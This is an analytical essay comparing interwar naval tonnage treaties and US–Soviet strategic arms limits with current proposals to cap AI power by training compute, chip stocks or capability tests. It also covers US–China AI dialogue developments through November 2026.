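# Naval tonnage ratios and strategic arms ceilings as precedents for capping AI power

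## The treaties, and the proposals to cap AI that cite them

From 1922 to 1936 the strongest naval powers limited the weight of warships that each could own. From 1972 to 2026 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces by number. Each agreement set a cap, an upper limit on what a party may possess or build. Among people who want governments to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI), some cite the treaties as models and others as warnings.

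In the nuclear agreements' names, SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for anti-ballistic missile (a missile that shoots down other missiles) and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

| Agreement | Signed | Parties | Central number | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | February 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Ended December 1936, after Japan gave notice in 1934 |
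| London Naval Treaty | April 1930 | The same five; only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted totals for smaller warships | Cruisers with large guns: 180,000 tons (United States), 146,800 (Britain), 108,400 (Japan); submarines: 52,700 each | Tonnage limits expired December 1936 |
| Second London Naval Treaty | March 1936 | United States, Britain and Commonwealth countries, France | No total; 35,000 tons for any one capital ship | Lapsed with the war in 1939 |
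| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers held at those built or under construction | Expired October 1977; both sides went on observing it |
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | 200 interceptor launchers each, cut to 100 by a protocol of 1974 | United States withdrew June 2002 |
| SALT II | June 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers each, due to fall to 2,250 | Never in force; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
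| START I | July 1991 | United States, Soviet Union (then its successor states) | 6,000 warheads each, by the treaty's own counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired December 2009 |
| New START | April 2010 | United States, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired February 2026 |

The 1922 treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. In practice that meant battleships and battlecruisers. Tonnage here means standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel and reserve boiler water. Article IV set the largest shares at 525,000 and 315,000 tons. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a short history on a US Navy website, rounds these to 500,000 and 300,000, which keeps the proportion the same.

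A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a ballistic missile, and a warhead is the nuclear explosive it delivers. Launchers and warheads stopped matching one for one when engineers developed the MIRV, a missile carrying several warheads that can each go to a different target. A missile with ten warheads adds one to a count of launchers and ten to a count of warheads.

Two treaties came between START I and New START. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) record in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of security agreements as guides for AI, that START II never entered into force and that the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty was in force from 2003 until New START superseded it in 2011.

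### Why the powers negotiated

The naval powers came to Washington in November 1921 mainly to save money. France and Italy had war damage to repair and could hardly afford battleships as well. Britain still had the strongest navy in the world, but the United States and Japan had emerged from the war with far stronger economies and were still building capital ships after the armistice. Japan, however, had chronic economic difficulties and too few raw materials. In the United States, Woodrow Wilson had proposed in 1919 to add more than 50 first-line vessels, enough to overtake the British, just before the wartime boom gave way to a deep recession. Voters in all these countries also tended to blame the war on the arms races that preceded it. Warren Harding, elected president in 1920, saw that arms limitation was popular, and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, convened the conference.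 Somogyi and Blanton rank the financial motive first, followed by the votes that each government hoped to gain. If they are right, each of the five governments already had its own reasons to limit its navy, and the cap was partly a way to coordinate this.

Budgets mattered less in the strategic arms talks that American and Soviet delegations opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The Soviet Union had been far behind in long-range missiles during the Cuban crisis of 1962. By the end of the decade it had almost caught up in land-based missiles, while the United States had stopped adding to its own at 1,054. Neither side could expect to gain much of a lead by building more of the same, but two new technologies threatened to restart the competition. The Soviet Union was building anti-missile defences around Moscow and the United States planned its own, which gave each side a reason to add warheads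 to get through the other's defences. MIRVs, which the United States began testing in August 1968, were a cheap way to do this because they let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Once accurate enough, they would also let one missile destroy several silos, giving an advantage to whichever side fired first.

In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, President Lyndon Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to agree to limits on missile defences. The two governments announced talks in July 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed them, and Richard Nixon's administration took them up in 1969. By then both states had satellites that could photograph missile silos, so each could count at least some of the other's weapons without its permission.

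### Ratio, equal ceiling, freeze

The Washington treaty is the standard example of a ratio, a cap that gives each party a fixed share relative to the others. For every five tons of capital ships the United States could have, Britain could have five, Japan three, and France and Italy about one and two-thirds each. Unequal shares make the parties' ranking explicit, and Japan, which came third, bitterly opposed the terms before it signed.

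New START set equal ceilings for both sides. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists three limits for each side: 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. A party above an equal ceiling has to cut and a party below it may build, but neither has to concede in writing that the other is entitled to more.

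A freeze lets each party keep what it already has or is building. In the SALT I Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building any more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The article on these launchers sets no total, but it left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600 by the American count. A protocol set similarly unequal limits on submarine launch tubes, with 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. A freeze is the easiest of these caps to draft because negotiators do not have to decide what each side deserves, and for the same reason it suits whoever is ahead at the time.

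Suppose three states hold 100, 40 and 10 units of some AI resource. A freeze would leave the leader with two-thirds of the total. An equal ceiling of 50 would make the leader scrap half its units. It would still hold half of the total if the other two stayed at 40 and 10, and its share would fall to a third only if both built up to the ceiling. A ratio of 5:4:2 would bring the leader to 45 per cent, but only once every state had built its full allotment. Limiting how much one party holds therefore does not by itself limit its share, which also depends on what the others choose to build or can afford to, and on what states outside the agreement do.

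### What it would mean to cap AI power

Capping AI power means limiting the AI that any one state or company may train or run, so that none gains a commanding share. Training produces a model, and the size of a training run is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the developer's computers carry out during it. Running the finished model takes further computation with each use. A limit on training compute alone restricts the size of a single training run but lets the owner run as many copies of the resulting model as its computers can hold.

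People who speak of limiting AI often mean a temporary limit on development, under which everyone stops at an agreed point until a condition is met, usually evidence that more capable systems would be safe. The draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, is of this kind. A permanent limit on share would instead restrict how much AI power each party holds relative to the others. It would have to last as long as AI conferred power, and the parties would have to revise its numbers as computers and methods improved.

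Someone could support a halt to AI development but not a limit on each party's share of AI power, or the reverse. A halt that leaves today's leader in front could be acceptable to someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of their systems. It offers little to those who mainly fear domination by one state or company, because a freeze preserves the lead. A share limit restricts the lead but not the total. Fleets in the ratio 5:5:3 keep that ratio at ten times the tonnage, and three states could likewise race each other into dangerous AI while keeping to their agreed shares.

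The 1922 naval treaty combined a ratio with a ten-year holiday during which, with some exceptions, nobody was to start a new capital ship. The ratio was to hold until the end of 1936 and then continue until a party gave two years' notice. The 1972 ABM Treaty was of unlimited duration, subject to a right of withdrawal. The limits on offensive nuclear weapons all ran for fixed terms: five years for the Interim Agreement and, according to NTI, ten for New START, with one extension of five. The open-ended treaties of 1922 and 1972 are therefore the closer precedents for a permanent limit on share, and both ended because one party gave notice.

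### How things stood in December 2026

No governments have negotiated a cap on AI, but the United States and China have a dialogue on it, which began in their trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, who said on 24 September that the two sides had held a first exchange on AI at the eighth round of economic consultations, in the United States. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the leaders agreed to continue. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said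 it would meet by November.

The expected agenda for the November round of US-China talks on AI did not include a cap. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, which had spoken to people involved in the talks, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides could discuss a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI. These topics raised basic questions about what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it does not. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described a similar agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans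 in command, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Whether the November exchange took place is uncertain. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, but the dialogue itself was scheduled for later. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, still listed the next dialogue as due that month. Both articles predate the 27th, so they show only that the dialogue was planned.

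The leaders' statements in Shenzhen went a little beyond the agenda. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said on 19 November that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The declaration in that headline, which Russia joined, opened no talks on nuclear arms control. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations. The only concrete detail came the next day, when Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

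The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have not yet decided which operations count as major. Even a precise version would restrict a use of AI without limiting its quantity. Trump has also declared, in VOA's account, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. His November remark is therefore not a sign that he is open to a cap.

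American chip policy suggests that the United States is not moving towards a treaty-style cap on AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. These controls limit how much AI China can train and run, but the United States imposes them without China's consent in order to stay ahead, whereas a treaty cap also binds the state that proposes it.

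Inside the United States, the closest thing to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The Associated Press reported that month that Trump and leading technology firms had signed it as a form of self-policing. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not limit the size of the models a company trains or the share of the world's AI chips it owns.

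### Who cites the treaties

Wasil and colleagues argue for learning from the nuclear agreements. They compared the purpose, verification powers, governance and handling of violations in five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification as its foundation and a way to adapt as the technology changes, and that AI agreements might attract members by sharing the benefits of safe applications. Of the five, only the START treaties capped the numbers of a weapon that rival powers both kept. The others are the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons, the convention banning biological weapons, and an arrangement on exports. The study therefore supports adopting the institutions and procedures of arms control, but it provides much less evidence on whether great powers would accept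 a numerical cap on AI.

An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks (2026) calls arms control for AI "problematic", citing both current politics and the technology itself. New START has expired, and there are now three major nuclear powers instead of two, none of which shows much interest in new limits. AI is a general-purpose technology with widespread civilian uses, so cheating is hard to detect and states do not want to disclose their capabilities. Nobody knows how large the military advantage will be, and the pace of change makes governments reluctant to accept any constraint. The article instead recommends confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It counts the US–China dialogue among these measures.

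The difficulty of detecting violations is the strongest of these objections, because a cap that nobody can check rewards the party that cheats. The argument from uncertainty is weaker. In 1969 nobody knew how far MIRVs would change the nuclear balance, and both powers were moving fast. They still reached an agreement within three years, although it did not limit MIRVs. Governments also do not have to choose between confidence-building and caps. One of the article's own examples is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding collisions and provocations. The two governments signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty there the next day.

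## What the treaties counted, and what an AI cap could count

A cap needs a unit that each party can count in the others' possession, and the count must bear some relation to power or there is little point in limiting it. These two requirements conflict. In 1921 navies cared about winning battles, but no admiral could measure his fleet's ability to win them in a way that a rival would accept, although a rival could measure the hulls of his ships.

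### Tons and guns

Hughes opened the Washington conference by proposing that the powers measure naval strength by capital ship tonnage. Most naval officers then expected battleships to decide a war at sea, and weight was a reasonable guide to what a battleship could do. Guns, armour and engines are all heavy, so a designer who wants more of one must accept less of another or build a bigger ship. Weight is also hard to hide. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, so anyone who knows the shape of the hull below the waterline can estimate its tonnage. The treaty required each navy to tell the others the tonnage, length, beam and mean draught of every new capital ship, according to the text on ibiblio, an online archive.

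A box 700 feet long, 100 feet wide and 30 feet deep holds 2.1 million cubic feet. A battleship's hull with the same length, width and draught tapers at the ends and fills perhaps 60 per cent of that box, or 1.26 million cubic feet. Thirty-five cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton, so the ship weighs about 36,000 tons. An error of one foot in the draught changes the estimate by 1,200 tons. An outsider could therefore tell a 35,000-ton ship from a 45,000-ton one, but would struggle to prove that a ship was 1,000 tons over the limit.

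The negotiators also limited calibre, the width of a gun's bore. This single number is a good guide to a gun's power because a shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its width. An American 16-inch shell of the period weighed about 2,100 pounds and an 8-inch shell about 260. Without a rule on guns, a navy could have put a few very large guns on a small ship. The British had done so during the war with some of their monitors, slow ships of under 10,000 tons that bombarded the coast with 15-inch guns. The definition of a capital ship therefore required a ship to meet only one of two tests, weight or calibre, so even a small ship qualified if its guns were above 8 inches.

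The fleet totals left each navy free to choose between many small capital ships and a few large ones. On their own, they would have let the competition in size continue. In 1921 the United States was already building battleships of 43,200 tons, and Japan was planning ships with 18-inch guns. Articles V and VI, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited any new capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. At that size, the American and British totals allowed fifteen ships each, the Japanese total nine, and the French and Italian totals five each. Aircraft carriers were limited to 27,000 tons and 8-inch guns, though each navy could build two of up to 33,000 tons.

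The parties also had to agree on what to weigh. Until then, each navy had rated its ships by its own convention, with different amounts of fuel, ammunition and stores on board. Standard displacement replaced these conventions for new ships. It includes the crew, ammunition, provisions and drinking water, leaves out only fuel and reserve boiler water, and is measured in tons of 2,240 pounds.

Leaving out fuel helped the navies that sailed far. British ships had to be able to reach the Far East, and the United States planned to send its fleet across the Pacific in a war with Japan, whereas Italy expected its battleships to fight in the Mediterranean. If one navy needed 6,000 tons of oil in each battleship and another needed 3,000, counting fuel towards a limit of 35,000 tons would leave the first 29,000 tons a ship for everything else and the second 32,000. Under standard displacement, which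 excludes fuel, both have the full 35,000, although the long-range ship uses some of it for larger tanks and the hull around them. In this example the definition gains the ocean-going navy up to 3,000 tons a ship without changing the 5:5:3 ratio, so a government that bargains only over the ratio and leaves the definition to technicians can lose a good deal.

The London treaty of 1936 defined standard displacement separately for submarines. The definition, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, excludes fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water.

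The treaty counted ships already afloat in 1922 at the tonnage their own navies had assigned them. Britain kept the battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, although nobody could build another ship of that size. Every navy could also add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each capital ship it kept. So from the day the treaty came into force, a fleet's official tonnage was partly measured and partly set by convention.

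### From launchers to warheads

Nuclear arms negotiators began with what satellites could photograph. A missile silo is large and fixed and takes many months to dig, and a submarine's launch tubes are visible during construction. The SALT I Interim Agreement therefore limited launchers. It did not cover bombers or land-based missiles on mobile launchers. A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so launcher counts became a worse guide to the number of weapons as both sides deployed missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs).

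SALT II, which never came into force, would have added heavy bombers to the total and, within that total, capped missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles at a combined 1,320. The negotiators still had no way to look inside a missile, so once a party had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule relied on flight tests because each side could watch the other's tests from outside but could not watch it load its missiles.

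START I made the warhead the main unit and kept the idea of counting by type. The parties attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile, such as three for the American Minuteman III and ten for the Soviet SS-18. Each deployed missile counted as that many warheads, whatever it actually carried. The rules for bombers were deliberately generous. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty allowed it to be equipped for as many as 20. Its Soviet counterpart counted as eight and could be equipped for 16. These rates covered the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and each additional bomber counted at its full capacity. A bomber with only gravity bombs or short-range missiles counted as one. The Americans defended the discount by arguing that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take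 hours to arrive and must get past air defences.

START I also set a limit by weight, which makes it the closest nuclear parallel to the naval tonnage limits. It capped the total throw-weight (the payload a missile can carry) of each side's missiles at 3,600 metric tons. Soviet missiles were generally heavier than American ones and could have carried more warheads than the treaty attributed to them, so the United States wanted to limit what they could lift as well as what they carried.

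New START came closer to counting the warheads actually loaded. The parties counted the re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) on each deployed missile. They counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. By then neither side routinely kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting actual loads would have given zero.

The differences are easiest to see on a single force. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in silos, each carrying three warheads and of a type that START I counts as carrying three. It also has 20 bombers, each carrying 16 long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The country then has 300 warheads in silos and 320 on bombers, for a total of 620.

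| Agreement | What counts | Missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Launchers | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| SALT II | Launchers and heavy bombers | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| START I (American force) | Attributed warheads | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| New START | Warheads on missiles; one per bomber | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| No treaty | Actual weapons | 300 | 320 | 620 |

A Soviet force of the same make-up would count as 460 under START I, because Soviet bombers count as eight warheads each. No treaty's total matches the real number, 620. If the owner takes two warheads off every missile, the real number falls to 420 and the New START total to 120. The START I total stays at 500 unless the parties formally lower the number of warheads counted for that type of missile. If the owner buys 20 more bombers, the New START total rises by 20, while the owner gains up to 320 weapons.

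The New START rule on bombers made sense as a bargain, even though it looks absurd as a measurement. Both sides knew roughly what the other's bombers could carry, and neither feared them as much as missiles. But the rule let each side add bomber weapons with little effect on its total under the cap, just as standard displacement had let navies add fuel without adding to their tonnage. Any unit for AI will also undercount or leave out something, and the parties would do well to choose what that is before they sign.

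### Training compute

Most proposals for limiting AI count training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would have ruled out two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

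Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are now much further above the limit. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Running at half their peak speed for four months, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or five hundred times the limit. The real figure for Astra is probably higher, since newer chips are faster.

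Training compute has practical advantages as a unit. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, point out that it is objective, that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and that others can verify it afterwards. It also tends to rise with a model's performance. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act also sets one. Both thresholds triggered duties such as reporting and testing, but neither prohibited anyone from training a larger model. The American chip rules of November 2026 use a related unit, the computing capacity a client rents, whatever the client does with it. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), data centres will need a US licence to rent computing power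 above a certain threshold to Chinese clients.

A threshold in FLOP needs counting rules just as a limit in tons did. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains several. Computers can do arithmetic with longer or shorter numbers, and shorter ones are faster to process. The draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot shrink its total by changing the format. It also sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training a model receives after its first main run, and treats any new training of a model from before the treaty as post-training. Owners of existing models could thus keep them and improve them within a fixed allowance, roughly as Britain could with *Hood*.

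Both texts add a rule on chips, since nobody can count operations on computers they do not know about. Parties may not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an H100 chip, 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025. In the version on the book's website, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task or share fast network links, and governments have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into a declared facility.

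The compute thresholds and the chip rule fit together fairly well. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Someone who stays just under the registration limit could therefore hide a run that ought to be monitored, but could not easily hide a banned one.

A count of training compute misses whatever happens after training. A finished model's owner can run more copies of it, let each copy reason for longer before answering, or surround it with better software, and none of this adds to the total. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, lists new paradigms and this kind of inference scaling (inference is the running of a trained model) as one route to that loss, and rates the route almost impossible to reverse. The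 count also misses better algorithms and data, which let developers train a better model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap and would restrict research as well, which is much more intrusive than limiting the size of a party's computers.

Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute does not precisely indicate how harmful a model may be, and they would use a threshold only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A threshold used this way can tolerate more errors than a cap can, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to file a report, whereas under a ban the developer would lose the model.

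The MIRI draft has a more basic gap as a model for limiting shares of AI power. It limits each training run, as the 35,000-ton rule limited each ship, but has no equivalent of the 525,000-ton limit on a fleet. One country could own nine-tenths of the world's AI chips, keep them in monitored buildings, and run approved models on them continuously without breaking the agreement. That omission makes sense in a draft meant to halt development, but an agreement on shares would have to add a limit on each country's total.

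### Chips

Chips are a more natural unit for such a total because they are physical objects, and a country has a definite number of them. They are also the basis of the most detailed recent proposal for a halt. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, which would last about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the paper's authors, explained in the Nautilus interview that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also limit the chips to running models that have passed a safety standard.

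Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, an op-ed that Mint carried in English, describe a sequence that begins with ending production of training-capable chips. As inference-only chips become plentiful, governments phase out the older chips so that no one can use them to restart the race. Some of the new chips would have one approved model's design and weights (the numbers it learned in training) built into the circuit. Companies already make chips for a single model but find them hard to sell, because a better model soon replaces the one in the hardware. A pause would remove that drawback. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared work in internationally governed preserves.

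The proposal relies on the small number of firms that can make advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Inspectors would have few factories to visit, so in this respect new chips are easier to count than new warships were in the 1920s, when each of the five naval powers had its own shipyards.

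*The Closing Window* rates tracking chips that manufacturers have already sold as considerably harder than tracking new production, and Eichengreen and colleagues warn that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census. Fithian is fairly confident that governments could find most existing chips, because they are expensive capital goods and a firm that leaves millions of dollars' worth out of its tax return gives up a large deduction. That argument works well for companies that pay American taxes but is weaker for a government that buys chips for itself and wants to keep them secret.

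Counting chips would also have the same problem as counting launchers, because an old chip would add as much to the total as the newest. The H100-equivalent solves part of this by expressing every chip's speed in a common unit. But memory and the links between chips also determine how useful a cluster is for training, just as two ships of equal weight could differ in speed and armour. The parties would need to revise the conversion when chip designs change.

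The line between training and inference may be harder to hold than the line at 8 inches. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, so a country with many inference-only chips and a small hidden stock of training-capable ones could divide the work between them. The strength of the cap therefore depends on which inference-only chips it allows. A chip with one model's weights built into its circuit would be of little help for this kind of training, because the model has to change as it learns. A chip that accepts any approved model is a greater worry, and its safety depends on how well it blocks unapproved ones.

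The hardwired pause does not address how power would be divided between countries during those ten years. Inference-only chips would have no numerical limit, so the country that builds the most could run the most copies of the best existing model. Eichengreen and colleagues warn of a similar problem among companies: the developers of today's frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. They do not propose a limit on how many chips a state may own, so their plan resembles a long naval building holiday without limits on total fleet size.

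### Capability by test

Governments care about training compute and chips because of what AI systems can do, and an agreement could limit those capabilities directly. It could, for instance, forbid any model that passes a given test of designing weapons or of doing AI research without help. Such a limit would apply however developers made the model, even if its ability came from better algorithms or more computing time when answering.

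In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the US government specify thresholds at which automating AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing AI down would be worthwhile.

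Capability has serious defects as the unit of a treaty between rivals. A developer can estimate training compute beforehand, but nobody can score a model until it exists, and by then the forbidden capability exists too. The score also depends on the testers' effort. The same model may do much more with more time, better tools or better instructions, so a test can prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. A government that wanted to keep a capable system could train it to fail or present a weaker one. Honest testers have trouble too. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode from September 2026, the AI researcher and writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

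Capping AI by test results would be like limiting fleets by their results in gunnery trials, which would have given each navy every reason to shoot badly. Tests are better suited to deciding when the parties should revisit the numbers in a cap on compute or chips. A bad test would then delay a revision but leave the cap in place.

### The claim that AI has no equivalent of tonnage

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects the search for a unit. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, which urges the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing, concludes that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It argues that nobody can count a model's parameters in a way that correlates with capability, and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

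Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and R Street is right that they make a poor unit. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, and the middle-sized version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, each have about 70 billion. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on some 1.4 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion. Training compute for models of this type is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 6 × 10²⁴ for Llama 3. Chinchilla therefore falls below the MIRI limit and Llama 3 is at about six times the limit, despite their similar parameter counts. But neither the MIRI draft nor the hardwired pause counts parameters, so R Street's example does not apply to either.

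Whether violations are invisible depends on their size. Eichengreen and colleagues agree that a small training run on a single computer may be impossible to detect. They estimate that to go significantly beyond Astra, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else. If an agreement covers only runs of that size, a cheating programme can be distinguished from a law-abiding one, though less easily as the threshold falls.

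R Street also gives tonnage too much credit. The treaty's list of retained ships has the American *Arkansas* at 26,000 tons and the British *Royal Sovereign* at 25,750, so *Arkansas* used slightly more of its country's allowance. But *Royal Sovereign*, which was four years newer, could fire nearly 50% more weight of shells in one salvo. Its eight 15-inch guns fired shells of about 1,920 pounds, for a total of 15,360 pounds, while the twelve 12-inch guns on *Arkansas* fired shells of about 870 pounds, for a total of 10,440. Tonnage also didn't measure the skill of the crews, and governments could declare false tonnages. Five governments were still able to build a treaty on this rough measure, so an AI cap does not need a perfect one.

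This reply has limits, because the treaty restricted more than tonnage. It also limited gun calibre and the size of each ship, and it generally let a navy replace a capital ship only 20 years after completion. Fleets therefore changed slowly, and a ton in one navy stayed roughly comparable to a ton in another for as long as the treaty lasted. No existing proposal would hold the other ingredients of AI so steady. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research are meant to do this, but they are also the part of the draft that governments would find hardest to accept and inspectors would find hardest to check.

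The relation between compute and AI capability also differs from that between tonnage and fighting power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. Suppose that one step takes ten times as much. If two countries are equally good at everything else, a 5:3 advantage in compute then gives one a lead of only about a fifth of a step in the best model it can train, which is close to parity. The amount of work that AI can do is closer to proportional to compute, so the same country can run five copies of a model for every three of its rival's.

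The nearest thing to tonnage in AI is thus a country's total stock of computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents or some successor unit. This stock is physical, takes years and a few identifiable factories to enlarge, and affects how much AI a country can run. R Street is wrong to say that nothing of the kind exists. Its argument is stronger on capability, because a given stock of chips will support better models each year as methods improve. A fixed number of H100-equivalents could remain a meaningful limit on one country's share relative to another's, provided that improvements in method spread to both. The same number would go out of date much sooner than 35,000 tons did if it were used to limit how dangerous the most capable model may be.

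## How each party's share was fixed

Once governments have a unit to count, such as tons or H100-equivalents, they have to agree how many each may have. The naval powers of 1922 started from their existing fleets and set unequal shares. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted unequal numbers in 1972, but the US Senate objected within months, and their later treaties set the same main limits for both countries.

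### The American offer

On 12 November 1921 Hughes read out a list of ships that the three largest navies should give up, without first asking the other delegations what they wanted. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States would scrap 15 capital ships under construction and 15 older ones, 846,000 tons in all. Britain would lose 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. As the remaining ships wore out, the Americans and the British could each replace them up to a total of 500,000 tons, and the Japanese up to 300,000.

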